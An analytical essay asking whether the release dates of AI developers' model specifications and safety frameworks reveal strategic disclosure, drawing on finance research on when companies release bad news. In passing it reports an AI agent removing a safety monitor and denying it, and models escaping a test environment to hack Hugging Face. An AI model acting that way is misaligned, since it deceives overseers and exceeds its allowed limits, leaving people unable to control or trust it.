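# Does Timing Show Motive? Research on Strategic Disclosure Applied to AI Developers' Policy Publications

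## What AI developers publish and what the charge of convenient timing claims

On 16 September 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced new safeguards for teenage users a few hours before a US Senate hearing on the dangers chatbots pose to young people. In *ChatGPT went from homework helper to confidant to ‘suicide coach’*, O'Brien (2025) quoted Josh Golin, director of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, who called an announcement on the eve of a damaging hearing "a fairly common tactic". The dates are undisputed, but it is an open question whether OpenAI chose its date because of the hearing, and what evidence could settle that.

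Critics raise the same suspicion about policy publications, which are public documents in which AI developers state rules for their models or for themselves. The charge of convenient timing is that a developer timed the release to limit the damage from a scandal, a hearing or a lawsuit.

### The documents

A model specification is a developer's written account of how its models should behave. OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the core of the document is a ranking that determines whose instructions the model should follow when OpenAI, a business building on its models and an individual user want different things. A small set of hard rules applies to everyone, but users and businesses can change a larger set of defaults.

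Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls its specification a constitution. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the January 2026 version as a detailed account of the values and behavior the company wants from Claude, and as a crucial part of how it trains the model. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, apply the word "constitution" to both companies' documents and stress that each is both a public statement of the company's values and a working tool, which engineers may use to generate training data or to score a model's answers.

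Few AI developers publish detailed specifications of how their models should behave. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* listed none for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. In August 2026, McMullan and Frazier still counted only Anthropic and OpenAI as publishing one. A month later, Microsoft AI released a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation.

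A safety framework is a developer's written policy on testing for severe risks and on what the company will do if it finds them. Most frameworks name capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and list the safeguards that the developer must have in place once a model crosses one. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. The research organization METR introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a published framework as of December 2025. Eight of them said under what conditions they would halt the development of a model.

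Most of this publishing began voluntarily. According to METR, companies began publishing frameworks in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to do so. Law now covers part of the practice. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* notes that companies signing the European Union's code commit to providing a specification of how they intend their models to behave.

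Developers also revise these documents, often several times, and every revision adds another date for a critic to compare with the news.

### Strategic disclosure and safety-washing

Strategic disclosure means choosing whether, when or how to release information so as to shape how an audience reacts. The information need not be false. A company discloses strategically if, for example, it finishes an honest and useful document on Monday but holds it until Thursday because more reporters will be paying attention then.

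Safety-washing is a more serious accusation, that a company presents safety work mainly for its reputation. Scholl's *Safetywashing* (2022) proposed the word by analogy with greenwashing, though a reader replied that people in AI ethics were already using it in 2018. Vaintrob's *Beware safety washing* (2023) defined it more strictly, as misleading people into believing that a company's products are safe or that safety is a high priority for the company. Academic writers use a similar term, "ethics-washing". *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, applies that label when ethics stops being a binding constraint and becomes a reputational asset.

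The people who promoted the word also saw its weaknesses. Scholl acknowledged that greenwashing often does some environmental good, and that some of the hotel managers who ask guests to reuse their towels sincerely care about water. A commenter on Vaintrob's post objected that outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so people could use the word to attack anyone whose approach they dislike.

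That difficulty may explain some of the appeal of arguments from timing. An outsider who cannot tell whether a safety framework is adequate can still look up its publication date. But the date is evidence only about the decision of when to publish, and a company can safety-wash even on a day with no other news.

### Three forms of the charge

The charge of convenient timing takes at least three forms, which critics tend to treat as one. Evidence for one form can be irrelevant to another.

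A publication is reactive if a past adverse event prompted it. An adverse event is a scandal, lawsuit, departure, hearing or critical report that harms the publisher's standing. OpenAI's latest Model Spec is an obvious candidate. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new version came out on 29 October 2026, one week after OpenAI said that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives a different reason for the update, which is that smarter models taking more consequential actions need to understand what people intend as well as what they literally ask for.

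The reactive charge holds only if OpenAI would have published later, differently, or not at all without the event. The drafting history is therefore the most important evidence. By OpenAI's account, dozens of people have contributed text to the Model Spec and several departments approve each update, so it is unlikely that the company reorganized the whole document in seven days, though it could have moved the release forward in that time. OpenAI also knew about the agent before the public did and chose the date of that disclosure too, so it partly determined the one-week gap.

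OpenAI lists public complaints and failures in its models' behavior among the regular causes of changes to the Model Spec. A developer that rewrites a rule after its model misbehaves, then publishes the new version, is publishing reactively, and most critics would want it to. The charge therefore requires both a causal link between the event and the document and some sign that the developer was protecting its reputation as well as fixing a fault.

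Pre-emptive publication is timed to come just before an adverse event that the publisher expects. The charge about the September 2025 announcement is of this form. Such a charge depends on what the developer knew. Congressional committees usually announce their hearings in advance, so a company can plan around one. A lawsuit may arrive without warning, and so may a newspaper investigation if the reporter didn't ask for comment first. If the developer had no means of foreseeing the event, a document that appeared the day before it is a coincidence. Invitations to testify, letters from regulators and reporters' questions are therefore better evidence of pre-emptive publication than the length of time between the document and the event.

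The remaining form of convenient timing is burying an unwelcome change when few people are looking. Unlike a developer that publishes to blunt a scandal, a developer that weakens a commitment wants to avoid readers, and may release the text late on a Friday, before a holiday or during a larger news story. It may also use bundling, releasing good and bad news together so that a new product draws attention away from a deleted promise. The relevant evidence is the hour of release, the competing news, and whether the company announced the change or silently replaced a web page. A researcher who only measured how closely publications follow scandals would miss buried changes.

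A developer can make an unwelcome policy change without trying to hide it. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Many safety advocates would call that unwelcome, but Anthropic's chief scientist discussed the change openly, defending the company's reasoning to *TIME*.

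### Four questions that critics often merge

There are four separate questions to ask about a document: why it exists, why it has the content it does, why it was published on a particular day, and whether it is any good. Microsoft's code of conduct shows that answering one of them can leave the others unanswered.

Microsoft released the draft on 14 September 2026. A Reuters report, carried by the Deccan Chronicle as *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), said the company had been working on it for five to six months, which puts the start in March or April. Two later events that a critic might cite therefore cannot explain why Microsoft began writing. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code. Days before the release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published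 an essay urging AI companies to slow down.

Either could have affected the text. The code requires Microsoft's models never to resist correction or shutdown. That clause might date from April or August, and readers would need earlier drafts to know which.

Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026) reported that the company tied the timing partly to recent hacking campaigns that used AI agents, which it saw as a sign that the industry could not wait, and that it did not specifically mention the July incident. By its own account, then, Microsoft was partly responding to events, but those events were not its own scandals. A critic who calls the code reactive has not yet shown that it shielded Microsoft from anything.

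Concern for reputation can also shape what a document says without affecting when a developer publishes it. As OpenAI described it in March 2026, the Model Spec opens with three goals, one of which is to maintain the company's "license to operate", a business phrase for the continued tolerance of the public and the authorities. Legal and communications staff are among those who comment on the text. A self-protective sentence in the Model Spec is therefore some evidence of why the document says what it does, but very little evidence of why OpenAI published it in a particular week.

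In other cases, the date is easy to explain but the complaint still stands. Gallagher criticizes Anthropic for publishing a separate and thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, just before SB 53 took effect. The law's effective date explains the timing well enough, but Gallagher objects that the document defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. That objection would be just as strong if Anthropic had published six months earlier.

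The way to judge a document's quality is to read it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 version with its predecessor, which he considered solid, and found the two similar in philosophy and in practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. Even if OpenAI chose the release date to distract from other news, that would not make the Model Spec any better or worse.

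### How far the comparison with company disclosure holds

For more than forty years, accounting and finance researchers have studied when companies release bad news, and researchers on corporate responsibility have studied the timing of environmental and social reports. Their work is useful here because they face the same kind of problem. Someone inside a company can choose a date, an outside audience will react, and an innocent explanation could produce the same pattern of dates as a guilty one. These researchers have had to find ways to tell the explanations apart without knowing what anyone was thinking.

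The comparison is weak in several places, though, most basically because AI policy documents are promises more than news. A quarterly earnings report describes something that has already happened, and investors can sort it into good or bad by comparing the figure with what they expected. OpenAI states that the Model Spec is not a claim that its models already behave as described, and that the document usually aims zero to three months ahead. There is no forecast to compare such a text with, so a researcher has to judge by hand whether a revision strengthens or weakens the rules, and reasonable people will differ. Gallagher treats the February 2026 change to Anthropic's policy as the loss of its core commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, argued that the old version had put the company under heavy pressure to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities.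 A researcher could therefore code the same revision as bad news or as a correction.

Promises also have looser schedules. Investors know roughly when a company will report its earnings, so they can tell when it is late. For most of the period since 2023, no one outside a developer could say when its next framework or specification was due. The developer therefore has more freedom to choose a date, and researchers have no normal date to compare it with.

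There are also few documents. Twelve companies have safety frameworks and three have model specifications. Even counting every revision, that gives dozens of dates, while a study of earnings announcements may have many thousands. Coincidences average out in a large sample, but with a few dozen dates, two or three can look like a pattern.

Finally, finance researchers can use daily share prices to measure how much an event hurt a company and whether a later announcement helped. But half of the twelve companies on METR's list, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had no publicly traded shares when METR compiled it. The others include Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google's parent company. Their share prices move with advertising, cloud computing and retail sales, and a new safety framework is unlikely to have a visible effect on them. A developer may in any case be trying to influence a Senate committee,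 a regulator or its own staff, whose opinions are not recorded daily.

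## What economic and social theory predicts about disclosure dates

Anyone who accuses a company of convenient timing assumes that it gains by publishing on one day instead of another. Economists have modelled when a company with news about its own value would gain this way, and researchers on corporate responsibility have a separate theory about companies whose social standing is under threat. The economic models start with whether to publish at all, since the better choice may change from one day to the next.

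### Why silence is informative

If outsiders know that a company has information and could prove it, they can learn something from its silence. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates this with students who choose whether to reveal their grade averages, which are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal theirs, the best estimate for a silent student is 2.9, the midpoint of the remaining range, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would do better by revealing theirs too. Once they do, the estimate for the remaining students drops to 2.45, and those between 2.45 and 2.9 have the same reason to reveal. This continues until only a student with a 2.0 has nothing to gain from revealing it. Economists call this unravelling, and *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) traces it to papers that Grossman and Milgrom each published in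 1981.

Real companies withhold a lot of information, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. Disclosure may be costly, for example because it helps competitors. In the model Smith describes, a company then discloses its news only if the news exceeds outsiders' estimate by more than the cost. If company values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and disclosure costs 10, companies worth less than 20 stay silent.

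Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move the share price without changing future earnings. One answer is that outsiders can't tell whether a manager has any news. Managers without news can't prove they have none, so a manager with bad news can pretend to have none. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, also found that this uncertainty leads to partial disclosure, in which companies reveal their better news and withhold the rest. Similarly, an AI developer that is withholding a finished safety framework may look to outsiders like one that is still writing its framework.

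### A worked example

Suppose a company's value is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, so the average is 50. For a listed company, the value could be the share price the facts would justify. For an AI developer, it could be how highly a regulator would rate its safety work after seeing all of it.

In a simple model, a company has a 50% chance of knowing its own value. If it knows, it can either prove that value to outsiders or say nothing. Outsiders accept a proven value, and they estimate a silent company's value at some amount t. A company that knows its value therefore discloses it only if it is above t.

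To find t, consider who is silent. Uninformed companies make up 0.5 of the total and are worth 50 on average. Informed companies worth less than t make up 0.5 × t/100 of the total and are worth t/2 on average. If outsiders judge silence correctly, t equals the average value of the two groups together:

t = (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × t/100 × t/2) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × t/100)

Multiplying both sides by the denominator gives 0.5t + 0.005t² = 25 + 0.0025t², which simplifies to:

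0.0025t² + 0.5t − 25 = 0

The only positive solution is about 41.4. An informed company worth 60 speaks. One worth 35 keeps quiet, and outsiders value it at 41.4.

The threshold is lower than the average of 50 because companies hiding bad news lower the average value of the silent group. Even so, about 71% of the silent companies in this example have nothing to report. Outsiders are right to value silent companies less as a group, but they would usually be wrong to accuse any one of them of hiding something.

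The threshold also depends on how sure outsiders are that the company knows its value. If they put the chance at 90% instead of 50%, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 24, and at 99% it gives about 9. An event can therefore prompt a company to disclose just by convincing people that it has information. A leaked memo showing that a developer had tested a model for a danger could do this even if the memo left out the results.

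### Why disclosures cluster after bad news

*Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2011) adds outside news to this kind of model. Companies can disclose before or after a public announcement that bears on their value, such as news about market conditions. Bad public news can trigger immediate disclosure, while good public news slows disclosure.

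Suppose bad news about an industry lowers the value outsiders assign to a silent company from 41.4 to 30. One company knows it is worth 35, and the news has not changed that. Before the news, disclosing this would have lowered its valuation by 6.4 points. Now it would raise the valuation by 5, so the company publishes. The same is true of every informed company worth between 30 and 41.4, so about 6 in every 100 companies publish at once.

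In the model, when several companies publish right after a scandal, they are the ones whose news is better than outsiders now fear, and the companies with the worst news are still silent. A critic who saw only the dates might instead suspect that the companies that published had the most to hide.

Jung and Kwon pointed out, though, that when managers respond to bad news by showing that matters are less bad than investors feared, they reveal that they had been withholding information. This inference works only if the company had the information before the news broke. A developer that ran new tests because of a scandal and published the results a month later had not been withholding them.

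Acharya and colleagues found that disclosures cluster after bad outside news only if companies could also have disclosed before it. By the time the news arrives, the companies with the best information have already disclosed. Good news gives the rest no reason to do so, but bad news can push outsiders' estimate below what some of them are worth. Without the earlier opportunity, bad news might lower both the threshold for disclosure and the companies' expected values, leaving the share that disclose unchanged. Smith proves a related result for values that follow a bell curve, where raising or lowering the average does not change the probability of disclosure.

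Clusters can also form when one company's disclosure prompts others. *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics* (Dye and Sridharan, 1995) gives the example of Citibank. After it reported the level of default on its Third World loans, other banks made similar announcements. In the worked example's terms, Citibank's report would have made outsiders surer that other banks knew their own losses, and so lowered the threshold for all of them. If several AI developers publish within a few weeks of a scandal, some may be responding to each other.

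### Speaking before the news arrives

The clustering model gives less support to the charge that developers publish pre-emptively. A company cannot take back a disclosure, so by speaking early it gives up the chance that good outside news will raise its standing more than its own announcement would. Acharya, summarizing the paper for a Harvard forum on corporate governance, writes that companies may therefore go through an "information blackout" before public news. If AI developers behaved like this, they would publish less than usual in the days before a hearing.

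However, waiting is worthwhile only because the outside news might be good. OpenAI had little reason to expect good news from the Senate hearing on chatbots and teenagers in September 2025. Under the model, it therefore had a much weaker reason to stay silent before the hearing than it would have before, say, an independent evaluation that could go either way.

*With a Grain of Salt* (Libgober, Michaeli and Wiedman, 2023) also considers the cost of moving a date, modelling companies that expect outside news of uncertain truth and can pay to reschedule their own disclosure. If delaying is cheaper than disclosing early, companies either prefer to wait or are indifferent. If disclosing early is cheaper, companies with good information do so before the news arrives. An AI developer with a half-written framework would have to cut short its drafting and review to publish early, so it should usually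 wait. A developer with a finished document can bring the release forward by a few days with little effort, so pre-emptive publication is more plausible.

All these models describe companies that want to reveal good news and hide bad news. Smith notes that in practice managers often volunteer bad news, and that the standard models cannot explain how often they do. Fear of lawsuits is one possible reason. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) cites the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, which agreed in 2012 to plead guilty and pay $3 billion for withholding information about the heart risks of its diabetes drug Avandia. An outside study had reported those risks in 2007.

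In Marinovic and Varas's model, a company that hides bad news risks a penalty if someone else reveals it first, so it has a motive to disclose. But if outsiders expected every company with bad news to disclose at a given time, they would treat silence at that time as good news, and any company could gain from that belief by saying nothing. Companies therefore disclose only with a certain probability, once their share price has fallen far enough. Even when a company times its disclosure deliberately, there may be no clear gap between the disclosure and the event it fears.

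### Burying news that a company has to release

Gennotte and Trueman (1996), in *The Strategic Timing of Corporate Disclosures*, studied mandatory announcements, where managers can choose only the hour and order of release. They showed that, under reasonable conditions, market prices reflect an earnings announcement better when the company makes it during trading hours than after the market closes. Managers who want a high price therefore have reason to release good news during trading hours and bad news after the close.

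Their second result is that prices reflect multiple announcements better when they come at different times, so managers should spread out good announcements and combine bad ones. This covers only part of what critics mean by bundling, which also includes hiding bad news behind good news.

A privately held AI developer has no reason to schedule disclosures around trading hours, but it could still publish when readers are off work or distracted. deHaan, Shevlin and Thornock (2015), in *Market (In)Attention and the Strategic Scheduling and Timing of Earnings Announcements*, argue that managers might want people to overlook bad news even if the share price adjusts fully, because bad publicity can damage an executive's career and make it harder to recruit skilled workers, such as computer scientists. They also point out that companies often move their announcements for harmless reasons, which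 makes it harder to detect a manager who occasionally moves one to hide something.

Evening releases also have an innocent explanation. Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2011), in *Corporate Governance and the Timing of Earnings Announcements*, suggest that companies publish after trading ends so that all investors have time to absorb the news and professionals who watch the market all day gain no advantage. This reason applies to good and bad news alike, whereas if companies are hiding bad news, it should be more common in the evening than during the day. Tests on earnings announcements have produced conflicting results. Motive is harder to judge from one weakened AI policy released on a Friday evening, because the release fits both explanations. A critic would also need to know when the developer releases changes that make it look good.

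### Legitimacy theory

Legitimacy theory, which researchers on corporate responsibility often use, assumes that an organization survives only while society regards its conduct as acceptable, because customers, employees and legislators can all withdraw support it depends on. An oil spill or a fatal accident opens a gap between what people expect of a company and what they see it doing, and the theory predicts that the company will publish something to close it. OpenAI's stated aim of maintaining its "license to operate" expresses much the same idea.

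A company whose conduct falls short of people's expectations can respond by changing its conduct and telling people about the change. It can also defend the conduct without changing it, draw attention to something else it does well, or argue that the expectations were unreasonable. Any of these responses could produce a new document in the same week, so readers cannot use the timing to distinguish sincere reform from safety-washing, and the company's later conduct is better evidence.

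Legitimacy theory and the clustering model both predict that companies will publish after a scandal, but they differ on which companies will do so. The clustering model predicts that the companies with the worst news will stay silent, while legitimacy theory predicts that the companies under the greatest threat will publish the most, and these may well include those with the worst conduct. Under legitimacy theory, companies that did nothing wrong may also publish, because a scandal at one firm can damage the standing of a whole industry. Most of the tests use environmental reports that companies issued after accidents.

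The theory's weakness is that it can explain opposite outcomes. A researcher can say that a company that publishes after a scandal is repairing its legitimacy, and that a company that says nothing is protecting its legitimacy by avoiding attention. Neither outcome supports the theory much unless the researcher has specified in advance which events count as threats and how the company would respond to them.

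### Promises are harder to verify than news

The threshold model relies on outsiders being able to trust what a company discloses. In *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, Dye (1986) acknowledged that his results depend on managers being able to make verifiable announcements. An audit or the threat of litigation might make those announcements trustworthy. In the worked example, outsiders believe the companies that disclose because a company worth 10 cannot claim to be worth 60.

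The promises in AI developers' policy publications mostly lack that assurance. Any developer can promise to halt work on a dangerous model without intending to do so, and readers cannot check its intention. If a company worth 10 can publish the same text as a company worth 35, publication after a scandal no longer shows that a company is better than people feared, and the reassuring reading of a cluster is no longer justified. Outsiders who understood this would give the developer little credit for its promise, whatever the date. A developer might still publish if it expected a less skeptical audience.

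Some parts of these documents are closer to verifiable news. An outside evaluator may be able to repeat a developer's safety test, and a developer that breaks its published framework faces legal risk under SB 53. The economic models should fit those parts better than they fit a general statement of values.

### Predictions for the three forms of the charge

The table compares the theories with innocent explanations that would produce the same dates. Their predictions are almost identical for reactive publication, because a developer correcting a fault and one defending its reputation both have reason to publish soon after the fault becomes public.

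| Account | Reactive publication | Pre-emptive publication | Buried publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold model (Dye; Jung and Kwon) | Likelier if the event convinces outsiders that the company has information | No specific prediction | Companies withhold bad news altogether |
| Clustering model (Acharya and colleagues) | More publication after bad public news, from companies that are better than people feared | Less publication while companies wait for outside news that might be good | No specific prediction |
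| Rescheduling model (Libgober and colleagues) | Companies wait for the news if delay is cheaper | Companies with good information speak first if that is cheaper | No specific prediction |
| Litigation model (Marinovic and Varas) | No specific prediction | Companies sometimes confess bad news before others reveal it, on dates that are partly random | Fear of penalties discourages concealment |
| Timing of mandatory news (Gennotte and Trueman) | No specific prediction | No specific prediction | Bad news comes after trading hours, with several items together |
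| Legitimacy theory | More publication after a threat, most of all from the companies under greatest threat | Publication before a threat that the company can foresee | Quiet release of changes that would harm the company's standing |
| Innocent accounts | The developer corrects a fault that the event exposed | A hearing gives staff a deadline for finishing work already under way | Staff publish when the text is ready, or choose an hour that gives readers time |

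## Large-sample studies of when companies release bad news

Listed US companies announce earnings every quarter, and researchers judge the news by comparing earnings per share with analysts' forecasts. Patell and Wolfson reported in 1982 that bad earnings news tended to come out when the stock market was closed. Penman (1987) and Damodaran (1989) found that it was also more common on Fridays. Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether these patterns show that managers were hiding bad news.

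### The conditions for hiding bad news

deHaan and colleagues carried out one of the largest tests, using US earnings announcements from 2000 to 2011. They took dates and times from four databases and kept an announcement only if at least two of them agreed, which left 120,165 for the main tests. The databases disagreed on roughly one date in ten, and an error of a single day is enough to turn a Thursday announcement into a Friday one.

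They reasoned that hiding bad news could work only under three conditions. Companies must change their announcement times fairly often, because a company that breaks a long-standing habit may attract the attention it wants to avoid. Attention must rise and fall predictably, so that managers can plan around it. And the news must be worse when managers expect less attention.

Companies often changed the timing of their announcements. Within a year, 81.6% of them changed the weekday of their announcement at least once, and 25.6% moved between announcing before, during and after trading hours. Only 7.6% of announcements came on a Friday, but 51.4% of companies made at least one Friday announcement during the period. Companies scheduled 88% of announcements after the quarter had ended, so managers tended to know their results before they settled on a date.

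The researchers measured attention by counting news articles about the earnings in the first 24 hours and timing how quickly analysts revised their forecasts. They also tracked Google searches for the company's stock symbol and downloads of its Form 8-K, the report a US listed company must file when a major event occurs between its regular financial reports. They then compared each company with itself at other times, so that its fixed characteristics could not explain the result.

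| | After trading hours, compared with earlier in the day | Busiest reporting days, compared with the slowest | Fridays, compared with other weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 7% fewer | 12% fewer | No clear difference |
| Speed of analysts' revisions | 7% slower | 4% slower | No clear difference |
| Downloads of Form 8-K | 19% fewer | 30% fewer | About 15% more |
| Google searches | No clear difference | 2% fewer | No clear difference |
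| Earnings relative to forecasts | Lower by 0.07% of the share price | Lower by 0.10% of the share price | Lower by 0.19% of the share price |

Companies released worse news in the evening and on busy days, when attention was lower, which fits the theory. Fridays are an exception to this pattern because the news was worst then but attention was no lower. deHaan and colleagues suggest that managers may misjudge how much attention people pay on Fridays or may have another reason for choosing them.

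The paper describes Friday news as 190% worse, but that percentage is large only because the average surprise was small, a shortfall of 0.1% of the share price. For a $50 share, Friday earnings were about 10 cents lower relative to forecasts than earnings on other days. The standard deviation, a measure of how much surprises varied between announcements, was about 75 cents, so many Friday announcements contained good news and many on other days contained bad news. A 10-cent difference is easy to detect across 120,165 announcements, but the fact that one company announced on a Friday is very weak evidence of whether its news was bad, and even weaker evidence of why it chose that day.

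Companies also gave less notice of bad news. In a smaller set of 54,946 announcements, shorter notice was associated with worse earnings, slower revisions by analysts and fewer downloads. But investors seem to have learned to distrust Friday announcements. When a company scheduled one, its share price fell an average of 0.28% relative to the market in the three days around the scheduling, before anyone outside the company had seen the results.

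### Harmless changes as camouflage

deHaan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe what managers intended, and think most changes in timing were harmless. Executives have other appointments, and companies take account of competitors' schedules. IBM, for example, said that it announced on the fifteenth or sixteenth working day but generally avoided Mondays, Fridays and holidays. Its weekday could therefore change from quarter to quarter without anyone planning to hide anything.

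These harmless changes make an occasional strategic one harder to notice. The attention data support this, since companies that switched to evenings or busy days still received less attention than they would have at their old times.

An invented example shows why camouflage protects individual companies even when researchers can detect the overall pattern. Suppose 1,000 companies move their announcements to a Friday. Of these, 900 move for harmless reasons, and 40% of the 900 have bad news, the same share as on any other day. The other 100 move to hide bad news. In total, 460 of the Friday announcements contain bad news, when a researcher would have expected 400. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times, so the researcher can be confident that chance alone does not explain it. But 360 of the 460 companies with bad news moved for harmless reasons, so a critic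 who accused all 460 of hiding it would be wrong about 78% of them.

AI developers rarely publish on a fixed schedule, which can similarly hide strategic timing. An odd date would be more informative from a developer that had always published on the same day of each quarter.

### Companies with fixed habits

Doyle and Magilke (2009), in *The Timing of Earnings Announcements*, found no sign of opportunism. They argued that companies with fixed announcement times had distorted the earlier results. If a struggling company always reports at 5 p.m. and a thriving one always reports at 8 a.m., evening news will look worse than morning news, even though neither company chooses its time to suit the news. They therefore studied only companies that switched their announcement times, and found that these did not report worse news after the market closed or on Fridays.

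Segal and Segal (2016), in *Are managers strategic in reporting non-earnings news?*, agree that a company that releases news on a constant schedule cannot be timing its bad news. They also cite work by Michaely and colleagues on corporate governance, which found that bad news was more likely to come out during trading hours, the reverse of the usual pattern.

Fixed habits cannot explain the whole disagreement, though. deHaan and colleagues also compared each company with itself, and separately examined cases where companies changed their timing. The news got worse when companies switched to evenings, Fridays or busier days, and better when they switched the other way. They attribute the conflicting results in earlier research to changes in how information spreads, differences in samples and methods, and the difficulty of getting accurate announcement times.

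The after-hours difference, 0.07% of the share price, is so small relative to ordinary variation that a simple comparison would need roughly 7,000 announcements in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. A study with many fewer switches might therefore find nothing even if some managers were opportunistic.

Doyle and Magilke's result also describes the average company that switches. If a few companies were hiding bad news in the evening while others released theirs in the morning for unrelated reasons, the average could show no pattern. Neither this result nor deHaan and colleagues' shows whether a particular company was hiding bad news.

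*Strategic timing of earnings announcements?* fits a separate statistical model to each company, which brings it closer to the individual case. It found that a company did not get a softer market reaction by switching away from its usual time. Pooling the companies gave significantly different results, because investors' reactions to earnings vary so much from company to company. This method needs a long run of announcements from each company, which takes some years of quarterly reporting to build up. An AI developer with five or six versions of a safety framework does not have enough dates for it.

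### Whether Fridays distract investors

deHaan and colleagues' finding about Fridays contradicts a well-known earlier one. DellaVigna and Pollet (2008), in *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, reasoned that if the coming weekend distracts investors, share prices should react less to Friday news at first and catch up later. They examined 143,583 announcements from 1995 to mid-2006. The immediate reaction was 15% weaker on Fridays, and the delayed reaction over the following 75 trading days was 70% stronger. In their model, managers who care about today's share price release sufficiently bad news on Fridays, while those who care only about long-term value have no preference.

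The data support that account less clearly than the headline figures suggest. The weaker reaction on Fridays came mostly from good news, so announcing then reduced the gains of companies with good results more than it reduced the losses of companies with bad results. Companies that announced on Fridays were also about 10% smaller by market value. DellaVigna and Pollet adjusted for size and several other factors, but acknowledged that they could not fully control for differences between companies.

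Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016), in *Are Friday announcements special?*, attribute the weaker market reaction to Friday announcements to differences between the companies that make them and those that don't. They compared companies that had announced on a Friday at least once with companies that never had, using only announcements made from Monday to Thursday. Investors reacted less to the Friday announcers on each of those days, which would not be expected if Friday itself were the cause. Among the Friday announcers, the market reacted to Friday news just as it did to news on other days. The result held for dividend changes, share repurchases, new share issues and mergers as well as earnings.

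Vedrashko (2016), in a summary with the same title as the paper, compares the earlier method to a study of how prostate cancer spreads that mistakenly includes women. A critic could easily make the same mistake with AI developers. If policy publications released on Fridays get less press coverage, that may be because the developers that publish on Fridays are less newsworthy.

Given both the direct measures of attention and the comparison among Friday announcers, it now seems unlikely that investors as a whole neglect Friday earnings. Some doubt remains because Chapple, Duong and Truong (2021), in *Are Friday announcements special in a continuous disclosure environment?*, report that correcting for selection removes the Friday effect in the US for other announcements but not for earnings. They found no Friday inattention in Australia, where companies operate under continuous disclosure rules.

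News released on a Friday might still be noticed. So few companies announce on Fridays that each may get more attention than it would on a crowded Thursday. Some readers also look for buried news. *Don't File on Friday* (Simmons, 2014) mentions Footnoted, a website that searched end-of-week filings for things companies might prefer to hide, in a regular feature called the Friday Night Dump.

Managers may favor Fridays for bad news even without a gap in media coverage. *Around-the-Clock Media Coverage and the Timing of Earnings Announcements* found that bad news still dominated Friday announcements after news coverage became continuous, and concluded that limited media coverage could not be the only reason for the pattern.

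### Friday evenings

Some of the strongest evidence of opportunism concerns Friday evenings. In *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news*, Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016) compared earnings announcements by combinations of weekday and time of day. They found that the worst news came out on Friday evenings and concluded that only these announcements showed rational opportunism.

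Companies' behavior around the Friday announcements makes the case persuasive. They were less likely to hold a conference call with investors, and they announced later in the evening than companies did on other days. Major restructurings were more likely to follow. Company insiders also traded in the direction of the news after the announcement, and the share price took longer to adjust fully. An innocent scheduling conflict would not explain why insiders profited from this slow reaction, though it might explain a Friday evening announcement.

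This is still a pattern across many companies, and any one company may skip a call because its chief executive is traveling. But the paper gives critics more to check than the date alone. For an AI developer, the equivalents might be whether it briefed reporters as it usually does, whether staff were available to answer questions, and whether other unwelcome news followed.

### Evidence from outside the United States

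Nearly all of this research uses US companies. Brandner, Theissen and Palan (2023), in *Earnings Announcement Timing in Selected Equity Markets*, studied earnings announcements by leading companies in France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom between 2001 and 2021. They found no evidence that companies released bad news on particular weekdays. They could test time of day only in Japan, where enough announcements were made during trading hours, and found no evidence that companies there released bad news at particular times. Friday was the most popular day in Japan, with 27% of announcements, so a Friday announcement by a Japanese company is not unusual.

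Brandner and colleagues ran 40 regressions comparing weekdays. One gave a statistically significant result, which they attributed to chance. That is reasonable, because at their 10% threshold about four of the 40 would look significant by chance alone. Critics who check many dates against many events are likewise likely to find some matches by chance.

But the European samples were too small to rule out an effect. The UK data contained only 99 Friday announcements. Earnings in those announcements were lower relative to forecasts by an estimated 0.69% of the share price. This was more than three times the US difference, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

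### Attention from the press and public

Investors have money at stake and many work long hours, so they may be harder to distract than other people, but AI developers write their policy publications partly for journalists, officials and the public. A study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Release Bad News on a Friday* (2019) looked at health regulators' alerts about drug side effects. People shared Friday alerts 34% less on social media, and 23% to 66% fewer news articles mentioned them. A Friday release might therefore help to hide an unwelcome AI policy even if it does little to hide bad earnings.

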